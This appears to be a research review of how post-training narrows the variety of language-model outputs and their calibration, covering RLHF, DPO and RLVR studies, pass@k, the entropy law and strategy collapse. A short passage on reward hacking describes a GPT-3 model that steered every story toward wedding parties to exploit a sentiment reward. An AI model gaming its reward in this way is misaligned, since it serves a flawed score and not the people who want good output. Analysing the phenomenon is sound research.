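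A single answer can present several views on a contested political question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this *Overton pluralism* and distinguishes it from giving each view as often as the population holds it and from adopting a perspective on request. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the apparent loss of diversity in aligned models comes from removing unhelpful content and combining points from several base-model answers into one longer answer. A model could therefore give nearly the same reply every time and still include the minority view, but current models do this only partially. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 Americans, and the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means representing every viewpoint.

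For a choice that affects only the user, such as which fruit to buy, the simplest solution is to ask. Once the assistant knows what this person likes, it doesn't matter how common that preference is in the population. The same approach can backfire on contested questions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer of the views people hold once the user revealed a belief.

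## Loss of diversity in chat models and its causes

Opinion surveys give researchers a known distribution to compare with a model's answers, but requests for a story, a summary or a slogan do not. For these requests, researchers measure how much a model's answers differ from one another and compare the result across models or stages of training. The findings depend on which kinds of difference they measure.

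### Ways of measuring diversity

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) measures diversity in two ways. *Per-input* diversity is how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ from each other, averaged over 500 prompts. *Across-input* diversity is how much the answers to different prompts differ, using one answer to each of the 500 prompts. A model that gives one fixed answer to each prompt has no per-input diversity but can still have high across-input diversity, whereas a model that sets every story in a lighthouse, whatever the prompt, scores low on both measures.

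Each kind of measurement can cover differences in wording or in meaning. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity of wording by counting distinct runs of one to five words, with a correction for length. To measure diversity of meaning, they used a neural network that converts a text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and averaged the similarity over pairs of answers. They also measured logical diversity with a model that classifies whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it, and they counted more contradictions as more diversity.

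Post-training can make a model's output more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from a base model with stories from a fully trained version of it. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

A few requests have a known correct distribution, such as a request to pick one of several options with equal probability. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap between the logits of the top two options exceeded 14, giving odds of more than a million to one. Raising the *temperature*, the number by which the logits are divided before sampling, would not help much, because the odds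 at a temperature of 2 would still be about 1,100 to 1.

### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. They first trained it to reproduce example summaries of about 120,000 Reddit posts, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and used it for RLHF, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. They also used it for *best-of-16*, which draws 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model without training it further and keeps the one with the highest reward.

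RLHF substantially reduced per-input diversity in wording and meaning, though not on the logical measure. Across-input diversity also fell, but by much less. Best-of-16 kept across-input diversity in wording and meaning at or above the level of the fine-tuned model. Its summaries also did better than RLHF's when GPT-4 compared each with human-written summaries.

Since best-of-16 and RLHF used the same reward model, Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the drop in across-input diversity. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't hold the strength of selection fixed. Best-of-16 can make a summary at most 16 times as likely as it is under the model that generates the samples. Under the optimal RLHF policy for β = 0.05, a one-point reward advantage over another summary multiplies the odds between the two by e²⁰, or about 485 million. An error in the reward model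 that has little effect under best-of-16 could therefore dominate under RLHF.

Kirk and colleagues also tried a larger KL penalty, which lowered both performance and per-input diversity. A larger penalty moves the target distribution closer to the fine-tuned model, which was much more diverse, so diversity should eventually have risen. The result suggests that training did not reach the target distribution.

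Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between models that follow general instructions. They suspect their measures work poorly on long answers, so their main result is based on short summaries.

### Loss of calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% probability are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice exam questions before post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Its calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

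Maximising average reward can make a model's answers less diverse even when the scores are perfectly accurate. Suppose that on some kind of question, a calibrated model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and each is correct that often. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the two answers average 0.6 and 0.4. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the first answer. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the odds of giving the first answer rise from 1.5 to about 11, so the model gives it 92% of the time, although that answer is still correct only 60% of the time.

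Accuracy rises from 52% at the original odds to 60% if the model always gives the first answer. But the developer can no longer read the model's confidence from its probabilities, which matters if a system has to decide when to consult another source.

The GPT-4 report compares the model only before and after all of post-training, so it doesn't identify which step reduced calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes the loss to the reward-based steps. It argues that supervised fine-tuning favours calibration because it fits probabilities to the frequencies in the data, whereas PPO and GRPO push probability towards whatever earns more reward. A further round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning restored calibration on seven benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model.

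### How similar current models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the largest study of repetition in open-ended answers, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and had each model answer 100 of them 50 times each. They measured the similarity between answers with embeddings, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

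Different models also gave similar answers. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or training on other models' outputs as possible reasons, but could not check because developers keep the details private.

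Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of the study with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked for metaphors on 12 topics and found an average similarity of 0.805 within each model, which agrees with the original result, but they dispute what the number means. Jiang and colleagues compared their result with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, even though any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length.

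A better comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs in the original data had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32% exceeding 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, though less than the first comparison suggested.

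The best-known example in the original study was a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper as finding "just two primary clusters", rivers and weavers, while another version of the paper mentions only two visually prominent regions in a plot. The answers were heavily concentrated on rivers rather than split between two ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors, 90.2% of the original answers and 80.5% of the new ones contained a river, and only 3.3% of the original answers involved weaving.

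The river is also one of the oldest metaphors for time, and nobody knows how often people would use it if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the responses people submitted. A high level of similarity also doesn't show that training reduced variety. Showing a reduction requires comparing versions of the same model.

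### Which stage of training reduces diversity

Early discussion blamed RLHF, partly because of a mistake about how OpenAI had trained one of its models. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, such as strongly favouring 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The post's original title attributed such behaviour to RLHF. Its author, who writes as Janus, then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that people had rated 7 out of 7.

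The correction doesn't fully rule out RLHF as a cause. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their tendencies from the samples. Choosing only top-rated samples is also a form of selection by score.

A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not settle on 97, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across the four prompts tested. One commenter objected that next-token entropy can miss repetition in meaning. A model might word each sentence in many ways and still end every story with a wedding party. The post later acknowledged GPT-4's loss of calibration as a case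 in which post-training did lower entropy.

Open models now allow more careful comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two of the model lines went through supervised fine-tuning, then *direct preference optimization* (DPO), then reinforcement learning. A third went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. DPO has the same penalised objective as RLHF but trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

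| Line | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards. Its supervised data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned version and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. DPO then removed much of that gain.

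The last two stages account for 28 of the 66 percentage points lost in Instruct, or 42%, and overall for none of the loss in Think. These shares show when the loss happened but don't fully identify its cause. DeepSeek trained R1, Think's teacher, with reinforcement learning, so Think may have inherited some narrowness that a reward objective had produced in R1.

RL-Zero's 93% is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm, because it had changed these models less and so had less opportunity to narrow them. They were not rewarded for writing good stories, and on that task they kept nearly all of the base model's diversity and won only about half of their comparisons with it. On a test of school mathematics they were right 50 to 61% of the time, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

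Some of the diversity a model loses can be wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct ones. More than 80% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on one of the coding tests. Stories can't be checked for correctness in this way. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a judge model rated the trained models' stories higher than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so a user who wants one good story is better off with the trained model.

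Other stage-by-stage studies place the loss differently. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that the older OLMo 2 lost diversity at every stage after the base model, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage with the largest drop varies between model families, and that some models are more varied than the data they are meant to match.

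Studies may disagree about which training stage reduces diversity partly because they measure diversity differently. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. Studies that track only one of the two can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

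Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy the distribution of its examples, so it can narrow the model without any reward if the examples lack variety. A model that perfectly copied varied examples would be just as varied. The lighthouse stories may come partly from narrow examples. Mozo Quesada and colleagues credit Hamilton and Mimno with tracing the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. An obvious possible explanation for the same pattern in other developers' models is that models are trained on one another's outputs.

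### Raters who prefer familiar text

People may give higher ratings to text that sounds familiar, which would put the fault in the reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They used a dataset in which people had rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness, and formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then checked whether people found the answer that a base model considers more probable to be more helpful. To describe the effect, they write the reward, apart from a noise term, as

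$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where α measures the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both estimates were clearly above zero. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Without the bias, answers of equal true quality keep their original probability ratio. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so a joke that was twice as likely as an equally good one becomes about 104 times as likely.

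That figure probably exaggerates the effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the bias really depends on the average, then for two jokes of 20 tokens each the exponent is only about 1.3, and the ratio rises from 2 to 2.4. At β = 0.01, it would rise to about 14. (Both calculations assume that the reward has the same scale as the ratings.)

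Some of what the study counts as bias may be a preference for clearer answers. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear writing tends to be more predictable. A designer who wants clear answers would want the reward to favor them. Matching answers on correctness rules out correctness as the reason for the higher ratings, but it doesn't rule out clarity.

Zhang and colleagues write that raters' bias toward familiar text can cause collapse even with a perfect reward model, meaning one that reproduces the raters' judgements exactly. If the designers don't share that bias, the reward is still misspecified in the sense used here. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that collecting more comparisons does not remove such a bias, because it belongs to the population of raters.

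The objective still determines how much the bias reduces diversity, because the exponent contains α/β. Raising β to 1 would reduce the exponent from 6.7 to 1.57 with the bias unchanged. Because the two causes multiply each other, it makes little sense to attribute the whole loss of diversity to either one.

### Reward hacking and one-sided signals

A larger error in the reward can also cause collapse. In an early experiment, researchers trained a version of GPT-3 using an automatic measure of positive sentiment as the reward. The model steered its stories towards wedding parties, whatever the opening. Presumably the measure scored weddings especially highly, and the model learned to exploit this. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* lists this as a case where RLHF did cause collapse.

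Reward hacking is a less likely explanation for the loss of diversity in the summaries from Kirk and colleagues' study. GPT-4, which was not used in the training, rated the RLHF summaries above those from supervised fine-tuning. A model that was mainly exploiting errors in its reward should have scored worse with a separate judge, unless that judge made the same errors.

None of these comparisons can serve as the test from the first section, because nobody has an exact reward for stories or summaries. So a drop in diversity during DPO or RLHF could come from the raters' preferences, errors in fitting those preferences, the training objective, or how training optimizes it.

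Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, avoid part of this problem by setting the training preferences themselves. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained models to always favour one side. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made that side increasingly dominant, including on topics absent from training and in free-form answers.

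The RLHF runs used the exact average reward and KL penalty over the available answers instead of estimates from samples. The collapse in those runs therefore can't be due to the sampling noise that makes the probabilities of equally good answers drift apart. Supervised fine-tuning produced the same result without maximising a reward, so the RLHF objective is sufficient for this kind of collapse but not necessary. The training signal also called for a one-sided model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides receive the maximum reward.

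To measure directly how much of the loss the objective causes, researchers would have to keep the starting model, the data and the reward fixed and change only how the objective combines the rewards. Xiao and colleagues' comparison of regularisers came close, but it left unclear whether the answers as a whole became more varied. The evidence so far supports only the limited conclusion that the objective can amplify small differences in reward enough to cause large losses. Calibration is the clearest case where exact scores would not prevent this. In chat models, however, much of the measured loss can occur before the objective applies, and some of the rest probably comes from raters who favour familiar text.

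### Effects on users

Several studies have found that people's writing and ideas become less varied when they use a chat model. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI assistance could improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar to one another. Karouzos and colleagues cite Padmakumar and He (2024), who found less varied content in essays that people wrote together with an aligned model, and Anderson and colleagues (2024), who found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas that were less distinct in meaning.

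The result for stories matches the grader's problem described at the start, since each story can improve while the collection becomes less varied. But these studies measure the effect of using an assistant, not of RLHF. People who all consulted the same textbook might also write more similar essays. Jiang and colleagues worry that such models will make human thought more uniform over the long term, but that prediction goes beyond these experiments.

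Dierking and colleagues also tested whether their models could answer from the side that training had disfavoured when instructed to, since a narrow default matters less if users can ask for something else. The models became worse at this as training continued. In most of the failures on multiple-choice questions, the model could no longer identify which answers matched which perspective. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the one-sided default.

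## Training on answers that can be checked

Mathematics and programming come closest to having an exact reward, which stories and summaries lack. A program can compare a final answer with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests, and return 1 or 0. Researchers call training on such scores *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The score doesn't depend on a rater's taste or on a reward model that imitates a rater, so if a model trained this way still loses something, bad scores are a less likely cause.

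Reward errors remain a possible cause of failure when only the final answer is checked, because a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning gets full marks. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such a reward still favours sound reasoning on average. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20%, and a model uses each half the time. The average reward is 0.55, so sound attempts have an average advantage of 0.35 and flawed ones −0.35. But on a question where flawed reasoning succeeds just as often as sound reasoning, training does not favour either. After Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B for 180 steps, it answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses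 still contained flawed reasoning.

Checkers also reject correct answers. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) accepted a response if any boxed expression in it matched the solution. This more lenient rule raised the untrained model's score on every benchmark. They infer that part of the gain from short training runs comes from learning to present answers in the expected form.

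Tests for code cover only some inputs, so a program can pass them all and fail on others, even though a model can hardly pass every test by guessing, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Proof checkers are stricter because they verify every step. The model trained on Lean proofs without a KL penalty, described earlier, also solved fewer problems after training when given many attempts at each, so faulty scoring can't be the whole explanation.

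### One attempt and many attempts

The usual measure in this field is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the same quantity that training maximises. Pass@k for large k shows which problems a model can solve at all, and it has practical value wherever a checker can pick the correct answer out of many.

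A model might be given ten problems, seven of which can be solved only with algebra and three only with geometry. The right method always works, but the model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, so it uses the same mix of methods on all ten.

| Share of attempts using algebra | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (before training) | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 90% | 66% | 89.5% | 100% |
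| 99% | 69.6% | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Using algebra more often always raises pass@1, and the policy with the highest average reward never tries geometry. A model that could recognise the geometry problems would score 100% in every column, and would also earn a higher average reward. The loss therefore comes from the combination of the objective and the model's inability to recognise those problems.

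The example is a small case of a general model that Liu (2026) analyses in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems, any change that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If, in addition, the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies that do worse than average overall, the untrained model overtakes the trained one at large k. Liu also proves that if every problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient, neither the success rate on any problem nor pass@k would ever fall.

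Liu presents this as settling whether reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, and concludes that it can only move along the frontier, not widen it. The theorem doesn't support such a general claim. It assumes a fixed set of strategies and the same mix of them for every problem, whereas a language model reads each problem before choosing a strategy. Even under these assumptions, Liu shows that the trade-off can disappear when there is a good all-round strategy, because shifting probability to it from specialized strategies need not reduce performance on any problem.

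Pass@k is only an indirect measure of variety. A model that produces only one solution to each problem, always correct, scores 100% at every k. A drop in pass@k therefore means the model has become less able to solve some problems, which is different from losing one of several correct solutions to the same problem.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues compared open models with versions trained with RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. They gave the base and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples.

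The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Two models trained with stronger recipes started almost 30% ahead of their base models on AIME but eventually fell behind as k rose. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern. In a training run done for the study, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

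Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't teach it new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. They also found that the base model gives the trained model's answers a fairly high probability, though they checked this on only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a compatible result, that training changed the distribution of models' final outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors.

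By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k.

These findings concern the methods of early 2025 and models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could change the result. Systems trained with reinforcement learning have since solved long-open problems in mathematics, so the early results don't show the limit of what the method can achieve. Those solutions don't settle the dispute either, because the newer systems differ from the 2025 models in much more than their reinforcement learning.

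### Guesses, longer training and overtraining

One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given a thousand attempts can reach the right one through bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They had a smaller model judge the reasoning several times per solution, and checked some of its judgments by hand. On ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model's training data ended before that year's problems appeared.

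The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model already reasons correctly within a few attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training data, all mathematics with whole-number answers, did not suit Minerva's physics questions.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a benchmark of school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. If those proportions held generally, requiring sound reasoning would hardly change the base model's score at very large k, which is hard to reconcile with the gap that Wen and colleagues report. However, the hand-checked samples are tiny, and Wen and colleagues' larger study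 relies on a model as judge. Programming benchmarks partly avoid the problem because correct answers are much harder to guess, and Yue and colleagues still found the base model ahead on them at large k.

Other replies concern how much training the models had. Wen and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 that could be read as counterexamples.

ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, found new patterns of reasoning after training but also reported a loss on pass@k. It attributed the earlier results to runs that covered a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. The other study, AceReason-Nemotron, reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting advantage on a programming benchmark.

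Yuan and colleagues find that longer training can also do harm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two of the harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Both this result and ProRL's can be right, because ProRL concerns a broader kind of long training than repeating one set of problems.

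Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to *overtraining*, in which most updates go to problems that the model can already solve. A small increase in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. At k = 256, this factor is about 198 for a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, and practically zero for one that it solves once in eight. Training typically samples eight answers per problem, so a single success among them suggests that further training on that problem would barely raise pass@256. Average reward doesn't account for this difference, because its factor is 1 for both problems.

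They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems that had been solvable no longer were, so the total fell. However, a model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. With a success rate of one in a thousand, this happens 77% of the time, so some such problems would be solved on a second test without any training. (Yuan and colleagues analyse this sampling noise separately.) Sampling noise less easily explains the result of an experiment on the training itself. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

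A full method based on this idea gives most weight to problems the model fails, and none to those it solves in at least half of its attempts. The table compares it with the same training recipe applied to all problems. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained on all problems | Trained mainly on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
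| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

The model keeps most of the gain at one attempt and recovers the loss at 256. Its improvement over the base model at 256 attempts isn't convincing on any benchmark, since it is at most 0.4 points on three of them, and the ten points on AIME amount to three problems out of 30. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees that total scores hide what happens, and recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved that the trained model no longer solves. In its experiments, on one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks, a protective method's advantage came mostly from avoiding such losses.

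### The entropy law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a regular relation between what models gain in accuracy and what they lose in entropy. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They used no KL penalty and no entropy bonus. Accuracy R on held-out problems followed the curve

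$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where H is the average entropy of the model's next-token choices and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, for example, accuracy would rise from 26% at an entropy of 1 to 47% at 0.5 and 60% at zero. There it would have to stop, because entropy can't be negative.

Most of the exchange of entropy for accuracy happens early in training. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the lost entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The curve relating accuracy to entropy stayed the same when the algorithm was changed. Fitting this curve to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

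The cause is a correlation between probability and advantage. For a softmax policy, Cui and colleagues show that one small step of gradient ascent with learning rate η changes entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\log \pi(y),\ \pi(y)A(y)\bigr)$$

where A(y) is the advantage of answer y. Reinforcing an answer that is already common lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one raises it. In the earlier example with two correct answers at 50 and 30% and a wrong one at 20%, the covariance is 0.032, so entropy falls. If the only correct answer started at 5%, entropy would rise until that answer was about as likely as the alternatives. In the experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive, because base models tend to be right where they are confident.

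Liu derives the same curve from an idealised model, which suggests why it is so regular. e^H can be read as the effective number of options still in use. If the options' success rates are spread evenly below the best one, the shortfall from the best grows in proportion to that number.

It is less clear how much of the lost entropy matters. Removing the wrong answer from the example and keeping the correct ones at 5 to 3 lowers entropy from 1.03 to 0.66 without losing any correct answer. The law doesn't distinguish this harmless loss from the loss of good alternatives. To test the connection between entropy and coverage, Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning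 for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also associates more severe entropy collapse with worse calibration.

Cui and colleagues don't think the ceiling is inherent to reinforcement learning. They note that studies using other starting models or outside training data saw different patterns, and that restraining updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance kept entropy up and improved results.

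### Strategy collapse

An October 2026 study, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, concerns a more dramatic failure, in which accuracy climbs for a time and then abruptly crashes. The study attributes the crash to the loss of whole strategies, and it defines a strategy by how solutions respond to training. Let U_i be the gradient of the log-probability of solution i with respect to the model's parameters. Reinforcing solution j then changes the log-probability of solution i in proportion to

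$$K_{ij} = U_i^{\top}U_j$$

Two solutions belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other and respond almost identically to training on any other solution. This grouping matches the solutions' meaning fairly well, even though it isn't based on meaning. On problems from MATH-500, pairs of solutions that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that used different methods.

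The first theorem covers GRPO and two of its variants. It assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, that the learning rate is very small, and that solutions are long. Under these conditions, after an initial period and with high probability, a single strategy takes nearly all of the probability on a given problem. The second theorem sets a minimum for the number of strategies that a model needs. With N test problems, at least m strategies per problem at the start, accuracy P, and a small chance γ that an answer to one problem is also the answer to another, the minimum is of the order of

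$$m\,N^{P-\gamma}$$

Training reduces the number of strategies while high accuracy requires many, and the study argues that accuracy crashes when the two come into conflict.

The argument is weakened because the theorem gives the minimum only up to an unspecified constant factor. For 500 problems with four strategies each, 80% accuracy and negligible γ, the formula gives 577, while a model with one strategy per problem has only 500. A constant factor of one half would remove this conflict. The study adds an argument about entropy to close the gap. It also reports that all the models it tested, from 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, satisfied the minimum, but this is weak support for a bound with an adjustable constant.

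The experiments used two Qwen models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Crashes occurred with GRPO, with both variants, and with two kinds of divergence penalty. The similarity of the model's sampled solutions, which takes little compute to measure, rose before accuracy fell. On GPQA, a science test with four choices per question, a rise in similarity was not always followed by a crash. This exception is consistent with the theory, because different questions share the same four answers, which makes γ close to 1.

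The researchers gave the 4-billion-parameter model hints suggesting four different methods for each problem, and it scored 43.3% on AIME 2026, no better than with ordinary GRPO. When they also penalised any method for growing faster than the others, it scored 56.7%. So exposure to several methods did not help unless training also kept them in balance. AIME 2026 has 30 problems, so the difference is only about four problems, but the models trained with the penalty also did better on the other benchmarks.

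### Objective, exploration, clipping and capacity

None of these results shows the effect of the objective alone. On a problem in the training set, average reward is highest when the model is always right, and pass@k is then 100% for every k. The KL penalty doesn't change this much, since the target distribution raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem. When pass@k falls on training problems, training has moved the model away from the objective's optimum on those problems. The same is true of a crash in accuracy that extends to the training set, because it lowers the reward that training is supposed to maximise.

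Limited exploration is part of the explanation. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight answers will contain no correct one 92% of the time, and GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong. With 32 answers, the figure is 72%. Yue and colleagues found that this increase improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained model as k grew.

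Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO also *clip* their updates, meaning they stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%. A token at 50% can reach 60% in one round, while a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%, so clipping may slow the reinforcement of rare but promising steps. But clipping isn't necessary for the loss of entropy, since Cui and colleagues observed the same decline in a run without it. Yue and colleagues found only small differences among six algorithms.

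Limited network capacity seems a poor explanation for the lost coverage, at least in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Distillation gave a network of the same size better results than the base model at every k, so a network of that size can represent a policy with wide coverage, but reinforcement learning did not find one. In tests by Yue and colleagues, a KL penalty with β = 0.001 also made pass@128 much worse, even though the target under that penalty is close to the filtered model, which can solve every problem that the base model can. The drop therefore comes from the path that training took rather than its target.

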